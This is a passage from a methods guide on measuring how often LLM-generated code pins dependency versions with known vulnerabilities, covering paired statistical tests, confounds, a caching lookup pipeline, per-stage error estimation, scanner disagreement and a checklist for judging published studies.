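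Matches also cluster, because one version can have several vulnerabilities. In Singla and colleagues' data, agents chose 924 vulnerable versions, which had 2,418 vulnerabilities in the severity table. A statistical test on the 2,418 vulnerabilities would treat those in the same version as separate evidence, although the agent made one choice.

If a researcher samples five outputs per task under each prompt, 1,000 tasks still provide only 1,000 independent pairs. The researcher should calculate the share of exposed outputs for each task under each prompt, subtract one share from the other, and analyse the 1,000 differences. Repeated sampling reduces the noise within each task, but testing whether the effect holds more widely requires new tasks. Running prompt A twice shows how many results change without any change of prompt. If 200 tasks change between those two runs, then 220 changes between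 A and B is not an unusual number, and only the uneven split between tasks that became exposed and tasks that stopped being exposed is evidence of an effect.

### Other causes of a difference

A difference can survive all these tests and still have nothing to do with how the model picks versions. The prompt may change which libraries the model uses. In this constructed case, web frameworks are vulnerable in 50% of uses and data libraries in 20%, whichever prompt the model gets:

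| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of web frameworks | 500 | 1,000 |
| Uses of data libraries | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Vulnerable share | 27.5% | 35.0% |

The vulnerable share rises under B only because the model declares more web frameworks. The model is no more likely to pick a vulnerable version of either kind of library.

To check whether a difference in rates comes from the choice of packages, the researcher can compare versions only for packages that appear in both answers to a task. If the difference disappears, the choice of packages explains it. This smaller comparison helps explain the main result but should not replace the main comparison, because the prompts determine which packages both answers contain.

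Prompts can also change the number of packages per answer, how often the model gives a version, how many of those versions exist, and how often the model refuses. A table of these four figures for each prompt often explains a difference faster than another test. Runs of prompts A and B should alternate, because if all the A outputs come from Monday and all the B outputs from Friday, an unannounced model update in between looks like an effect of the prompt.

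### What a surviving difference shows

If the prompts differ only in one phrase, and the difference in rates holds up after these checks, the researcher can conclude that the phrase changes how often this model's answers to tasks like these contain dependency versions with known vulnerabilities. This causal finding can be enough to justify changing a prompt or adding a check before installation.

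A difference in match rates between prompts does not show that the model meant to choose vulnerable versions. A phrase that mentions an old server or a large company may resemble training examples with older dependency files. The model could then write older versions without representing them internally as vulnerable, and the counts would look the same as if it had picked them because they were vulnerable.

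When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code instead, they attributed the choice to following another part of the project in 76.5% of cases. The controlled comparison supports that explanation, because changing the other code changed the results. The agents' answers alone would be weak evidence, since a model can recognise a flaw when asked about it without having considered it while writing the code.

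A comparable experiment for dependency versions would keep the suspect phrase and change the proposed cause. If the phrase works by suggesting an old system, then stating in both prompts that the program will run on a current Python release should shrink the difference between their results. A separate test could ask the model which of two releases has a known vulnerability. If it does no better than guessing on the releases it wrote, it is unlikely to have chosen vulnerable releases deliberately. If it answers correctly, it had the information available, but that information may not have affected which version it chose.

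## Running the pipeline at scale and measuring its errors

A significance test treats every recorded match as correct. Nobody can read all the outputs in a run of 100,000, and the same lookup error can recur in hundreds of them. Researchers therefore need to keep the pipeline's inputs fixed and estimate how often its results are wrong.

### Looking each thing up once

The pipeline should deduplicate its requests to every service, as it does for OSV's batch queries. A cache holds the responses:

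```
function ask(service, question, snapshot):
    key = (service, question, snapshot)
    if cache has key: return cache[key]

    wait for this service's next free slot
    response = send(question)
    append to log: key, time, status, body, hash of body

    if status is 200: answer = response.body
    else if status is 404: answer = ABSENT
    else: return UNKNOWN            # not cached; retry later

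    cache[key] = answer
    return answer
```

The last branch prevents a timeout from making a real package look hallucinated or a vulnerable version look clean. Names that are still unknown after several retries should have a separate count in the results. A separate queue for each service keeps requests within its rate limit. Churilov's rate of one request per second is a polite default.

The key must include everything that can change the result. For a resolver run, that means the manifest lines in order, the Python version, the platform, the date limit and the resolver's version. For an advisory lookup, it means the hash of the downloaded database.

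Live services that offer no download need a different safeguard. In *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026) built a reference list of vulnerable versions from OSV, ran five tools on it, then rebuilt the list. They would discard the run if the hashes of the two lists differed. The accepted run, on 28 March 2026, took just under four and a half hours.

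Thirteen days later they rebuilt the list with the same settings, and 32 of its 1,000 entries had changed. The scanner Trivy also found ten more Maven vulnerabilities, although the Maven entries had not changed, so Trivy's data or matching rules must have. A study that scans one model's dependencies in March and another's in April would mix such changes with differences between the models.

Each match should carry enough evidence for someone to check it without rerunning anything:

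```
output     A-0417, requirements.txt, line 2
text       requests==2.31.0
package    requests (name as written)
version    2.31.0 (pinned)
advisory   GHSA-9hjg-9r4m-mvj7
reason     version is in the record's list
database   hash of the downloaded file
code       commit of the pipeline
```

When somebody fixes a bug, the pipeline should write new results beside the old ones. Comparing the two sets line by line shows whether the fix changed only what it was meant to change.

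### The workload for 100,000 outputs

The ten models that Wang and colleagues tested named about 2.9 libraries per answer, averaged over both prompts, which suggests about 290,000 library uses in 100,000 outputs. The vulnerable versions appeared about five times each in 10,000 answers. A run ten times larger should have more repetition, so this estimate assumes fifteen uses per distinct package-version pair, which gives roughly 20,000 pairs. The other quantities and speeds are also assumptions.

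| Work | Amount | Assumed speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry records | 8,000 names | 1 per second | 2.2 hours |
| Repeat checks of missing names | 2,000 names, 3 checks each | 1 per second | 1.7 hours |
| OSV batch queries | 40 batches of 500 pairs | A few seconds each | Minutes |
| Full OSV records | 4,000 records | 1 per second | 1.1 hours |
| Resolver runs | 60,000 distinct manifests | 3 seconds, 16 at once | 3.1 hours |
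| Base image scans | 300 digests | 2 minutes, 4 at once | 2.5 hours |
| Trial installations | 500 answers | 3 minutes, 8 at once | 3.1 hours |
| Hand labelling | 1,100 items | 2 minutes each | 37 hours |

The machine work totals about 14 hours, not counting the time to generate the outputs or the wait between rounds of registry checks. Without a cache, 290,000 registry requests at one per second would take more than three days. Installing every answer in a container would take 26 days at the assumed speed, so the table includes only a sample. Labelling takes the most time, roughly a week of one person's work, and is probably also the part a researcher in a hurry will drop.

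### Why one error can matter so much

In PinTrace, the ten most frequent vulnerable package-version pairs account for 26.34% of the 6,378 vulnerable assignments, or about 1,680. One of them, django 6.0.1, appears 400 times. The 1,279 pairs outside the top ten average fewer than four assignments each.

A wrong verdict on that pair could change the result for up to 400 of the 10,000 answers. Average exposure across the ten models is 50%, so this one record could lower it to 46%. The drop would be smaller if some of those answers also contain another vulnerable package.

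This concentration also reduces the work of checking. A person can verify the ten most common pairs in an afternoon, which covers a quarter of the assignments. The same applies to the most frequent unmatched names, as Churilov's corrections showed.

### Measuring the errors

Precision is the share of reported items that are right, and recall is the share of real items that the pipeline found. Each stage needs its own sample, because a single end-to-end score doesn't show which stage caused the errors.

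| Stage | Sample | What the labeller decides |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 200 raw outputs | Which declarations the text contains |
| Name matching | 200 imports | Which package the code needs |
| Version choice | 200 uses | Which version the stated rules give |
| Resolution | 100 resolved answers | Which packages a real installation adds |
| Advisory lookup | 200 matches and 200 non-matches | Whether the advisory covers the version |

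The labeller should read the raw output before seeing what the extractor found, and should not know which model wrote it. A second person can label part of the sample to show how often the labelling rules are ambiguous. The sample should include every model, prompt and extraction method, since rarely used methods such as the regular-expression fallback probably have the most errors.

The Wilson interval, which Churilov also uses, works well for shares near 0 or 100%. For a share p in a sample of n:

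```
centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
margin = z · sqrt(p(1-p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)
z = 1.96 for a 95% interval
```

Suppose a researcher checks the ten commonest pairs in a set like PinTrace's and finds that one, with 400 assignments, is a false match. The other 1,280 assignments in that group are right. In a random sample of 200 from the remaining 4,698, 188 (94%) are right, with an interval of 89.8% to 96.5%. Overall precision is then:

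```
(1,280 + 0.94 × 4,698) / 6,378 = 89.3%
```

The interval is about 86% to 91%. A plain average of the two groups would be wrong because the groups differ in size.

Recall is harder to estimate. If 4 of 200 sampled non-matches are vulnerable and the run has 9,000 non-matches, the best estimate is 180 missed cases, but the confidence interval runs from about 70 to 450.

Estimates for individual models are even less precise because the samples are smaller. Twenty outputs from one model might contain 60 declarations. If the extractor finds 57 of them, its recall is 95%, with a confidence interval of 86% to 98%. A sample of this size can reveal a format that the extractor handles badly, but it is too small to rank models with similar results.

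Researchers can also plant answers whose correct results they already know. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) describes how earlier studies obtained correct component lists, either from real projects (for instance, by using the package manager's output) or from small synthetic projects built to test particular abilities. Researchers can use the real projects for realistic cases and the synthetic ones for difficult cases.

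For generated code, useful planted answers include an install command with several packages, an import of PIL, a Dockerfile with two stages and a version that was never released. Versions on either side of a fix, such as requests 2.32.3 and 2.32.4, test the version-range comparison. The researcher should run the planted answers through every stage and remove them before computing rates. Recall on planted answers covers only the faults that somebody thought of, so the researcher should not average it with recall on real outputs.

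Suppose the pipeline finds 900 vulnerabilities and a second scanner finds 850, with 800 appearing in both lists. The 150 that only one tool found are the best cases to inspect by hand. If the two tools missed vulnerabilities independently, the true total would be about 900 × 850 / 800 = 956, six more than the 950 distinct vulnerabilities the tools found. But most scanners draw on GitHub's advisories and tend to miss the same vulnerabilities, so the true total is probably higher.

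When two scanners disagree, both should first be run on exactly the same list of packages and versions. *Vexed by VEX tools* takes this approach, testing separately how the component list, the vulnerability identifiers and the databases affect agreement.

### How errors at different stages combine

In a constructed run, the models' answers contain 3,000 declarations, of which 1,000 (33.3%) are vulnerable. Each stage handles most of the vulnerable ones correctly:

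| Stage | Share handled correctly | Vulnerable declarations left |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 95% | 950 |
| Name matching | 97% | 922 |
| Version choice | 96% | 885 |
| Advisory lookup | 98% | 867 |

No stage looks bad alone, but together the stages lose 13% of the vulnerable declarations. Suppose the pipeline also wrongly flags 60 clean declarations, and the extractor misses 150 declarations in total but adds 150 ordinary words that happen to be package names. The reported rate is then 927 out of 3,000, or 30.9%.

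The measured rate is only 2.4 points too low, because some of the false matches offset missed ones. A rate can therefore be nearly right while many individual matches are wrong, which matters to anyone who uses the matches to warn developers. With precision of 93.5% and recall of 86.7%, the researcher can estimate the true count as 927 × 0.935 / 0.867, or about 1,000. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the labelled samples used to measure precision and recall.

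Comparisons between models are more fragile because the extractor may miss more of one model's declarations than another's. Suppose two models each write one vulnerable package in half of their answers. The extractor finds 95% of the first model's declarations but only 80% of the second's, because the second often uses an unusual format. With the other stages unchanged, the measured exposure is 43.4% for the first model and 36.5% for the second. With 1,000 answers from each, that gap would easily pass a significance test, even though the true rates are equal.

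Multiplying the stages' accuracy rates also assumes that their errors are independent, but an obscure package may be harder both to match and to look up. The researcher should therefore label a few hundred answers from start to finish and compare the overall accuracy with that product.

### How much the tools disagree

*A Comparative Study of Vulnerability Reporting by Software Composition Analysis Tools* (Imtiaz, Thorn and Williams, 2021) compared nine tools on OpenMRS, a web application for medical records with 547 distinct Maven dependencies and 2,213 from npm. The number of vulnerable dependencies they reported ranged from 17 to 332 for Maven and from 32 to 239 for npm. Manual checks suggested that the accuracy of each tool's vulnerability database was a major cause of the variation.

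The range also reflects differences in what the tools covered. One commercial tool returned results for only 37 of the projects, and another monitored the application while it ran. Imtiaz and colleagues therefore show how much a buyer's results could depend on the choice of tool, but not how well each tool looks up a known version.

Mandl and colleagues tested the lookup more directly by giving every tool the same packages and versions. Their list had 250 vulnerability entries from each of four ecosystems. The table gives recall for two of the ecosystems and for all four combined.

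| Tool | All four | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Dependency-Track | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Snyk | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Sonatype OSS Index | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

Dependency-Track, an open-source platform, is perfect on npm but misses almost a third of the PyPI entries. A Python study should therefore choose a scanner based on its Python results rather than its overall score.

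The data behind the npm column are weak. Mandl and colleagues count 66 npm components, but their averages make sense only if these are 66 versions of eight packages. One package accounts for 200 of the 250 entries. In the rebuilt list, a newer advisory for the npm package vite replaced an older one in 20 entries, and OSS Index's npm recall rose from 0.32 to 0.40.

The study's measure of false alarms needs even more care. The study counts a finding as false if it isn't on the reference list, but the list stops at 250 entries per ecosystem and includes only some of the advisories for each version. If a tool reports a genuine advisory that was left off the list, that counts as a false positive. This makes the study poor evidence about precision, though it is good evidence about missed vulnerabilities.

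The researchers ran each tool twice, got the same results from it both times, and entered both runs in their significance tests, which doubled every count. Repeating a lookup that always gives the same answer adds no evidence. Their conclusions still hold when the counts are halved.

Tools also differ in how they list a program's components, before any vulnerability lookup. Such a list is called a software bill of materials (SBOM). *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) compared SBOMs from GitHub, Microsoft's SBOM Tool, Syft and Trivy for 10,000 popular repositories in ten languages. GitHub's and Microsoft's tools tended to list more components, while Syft and Trivy often left out exact versions. GitHub's SBOMs led to more vulnerability matches in nearly every language, though the extra matches may not be correct.

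*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) measured the accuracy of tools on a set of Python projects with known components. The tool gh-sbom got the version field right for 66.6% of packages. When a project gave no version for a package, a tool was counted as correct only if it also left the version empty. This rule is right for measuring what a model wrote, but it would count every fallback version that a pipeline fills in as an error.

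Lockfiles remove much of this disagreement. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* found that Syft and Trivy agreed completely with the correct list of dependencies when they had lockfiles. Because that list came from the same lockfiles, the test shows that the tools read them properly but doesn't show whether the lockfiles match what a user would install.

Even a complete list of declared dependencies can miss some vulnerable code. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) tested composition analysis tools on Java projects in which vulnerable code appeared under a different component name, and the tools handled them inconsistently. A model that copies a library's function into its answer creates a similar problem, because the copied code has no declaration to look up.

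### Auditing two surprising results

Wang and colleagues' figure of 95.11% for vulnerable pairs with no CVE-free release in the same major series comes from 1,226 of 1,289 distinct pairs. Public records for four packages give a mixed picture as of the end of February 2026:

| Series | Release with fixes for the known flaws | Same-series upgrade? |
|---|---|---|
| requests 2.x | 2.32.4 | Yes |
| Django 4.x | 4.2.28 | Yes |
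| Django 5.x | 5.2.11 | Yes |
| Django 6.x | 6.0.2 | Yes |
| flask 3.x | 3.1.3 | Yes |
| flask 2.x | None | No |
| pillow 9.x | None | No |

The three Django releases came out on 3 February 2026. The February flask advisory covers the whole 2.x series. Mandl and colleagues' data include at least two vulnerabilities in pillow 9.5.0, the last release of its series.

The claim is therefore right for some series, particularly old ones that maintainers no longer patch, but wrong for several of the most common pairs, including requests 2.31.0 and Django 6.0.1. The 63 pairs that have a clean alternative would have to include every vulnerable version of requests 2.x, flask 3.x and Django 4.x to 6.x in the models' answers. That is possible, but then few of the 63 could come from the other 260 or so libraries.

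The apparent gap between PinTrace's registry data and its advisories would hide the Django and flask fixes, but not the requests fix from June 2025. There may be another fault, or the 63 pairs may really include all of these versions. Wang and colleagues released their code and data, so a researcher could find out by listing the 63 pairs and repeating the search with registry data from the same day as the advisories.

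Whether a clean release exists also depends on the date of the check. Django's next security releases were 6.0.3, 5.2.12 and 4.2.29, but in June 2026 the project fixed new flaws only in 6.0.6 and 5.2.15 (Bidart, 2026, *Django security releases issued*). If those flaws also affect 4.2, a later study could correctly find no clean release in the 4.x series.

Under the manifest prompt, 63 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 521 vulnerable uses (12.09%) were severe, a far lower share than for any of the other nine models. Under the comment prompt, its severe share was 70.75%.

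A version has the same severity rating whichever model declares it, so DeepSeek could reach 12% only if its vulnerable versions were very different from those of the other models. That seems unlikely, because about half of its versions came from the same fallback rule that supplied versions for the other models.

DeepSeek also has an unusually high number of vulnerable uses per exposed answer, at 2.2. Eight of the other models have between 1.4 and 1.7, and only Kimi-K2.5 is higher, at 2.9. A few long or repeated manifests full of lower-rated packages could produce both this pattern and the earlier one.

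The 63 could also be 363 with a digit missing, since 363 out of 521 is 69.7%. But the published percentage matches 63, so the digit would have been lost before the percentage was calculated. A third possibility is that one batch lost its severity scores and the pipeline counted the missing scores as low.

The first test is to compare the ratings given to the same package and version across models. Any difference would mean the fault is in the processing. If the ratings match, a list of DeepSeek's most frequent vulnerable package-version pairs should show what is unusual about its manifests. The figure is still unexplained, so it isn't reliable evidence that DeepSeek picks less dangerous versions.

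### A checklist for judging a published study

| Check | Risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Do the printed counts reproduce each percentage? | The denominator may differ from the stated one |
| Do the results separate refusals, failed parses and unknown lookups? | Failures may count as safe answers |
| Did the researchers map import names to packages? | Correct code may count as hallucination |
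| Do the results separate pinned, ranged, fallback and invalid versions? | The researchers' rule may have produced the finding |
| Do the registry data and advisories come from the same day? | Releases may look vulnerable only because their fixes are missing |
| Is it clear whether transitive packages are included? | Readers may compare rates that cover different things |
| Did the researchers merge records for the same vulnerability? | One flaw may count two or three times |
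| Do base images have their own table? | Operating-system flaws may swamp the packages |
| Is there a hand-labelled error rate for each stage and model? | A parsing difference may look like a model difference |
| Does the result survive without the ten commonest pairs? | One record may drive the conclusion |
| Did a second scanner give the same ranking? | The ranking may belong to the tool |
| Can others obtain the outputs and the evidence for each match? | Nobody can investigate an odd figure |
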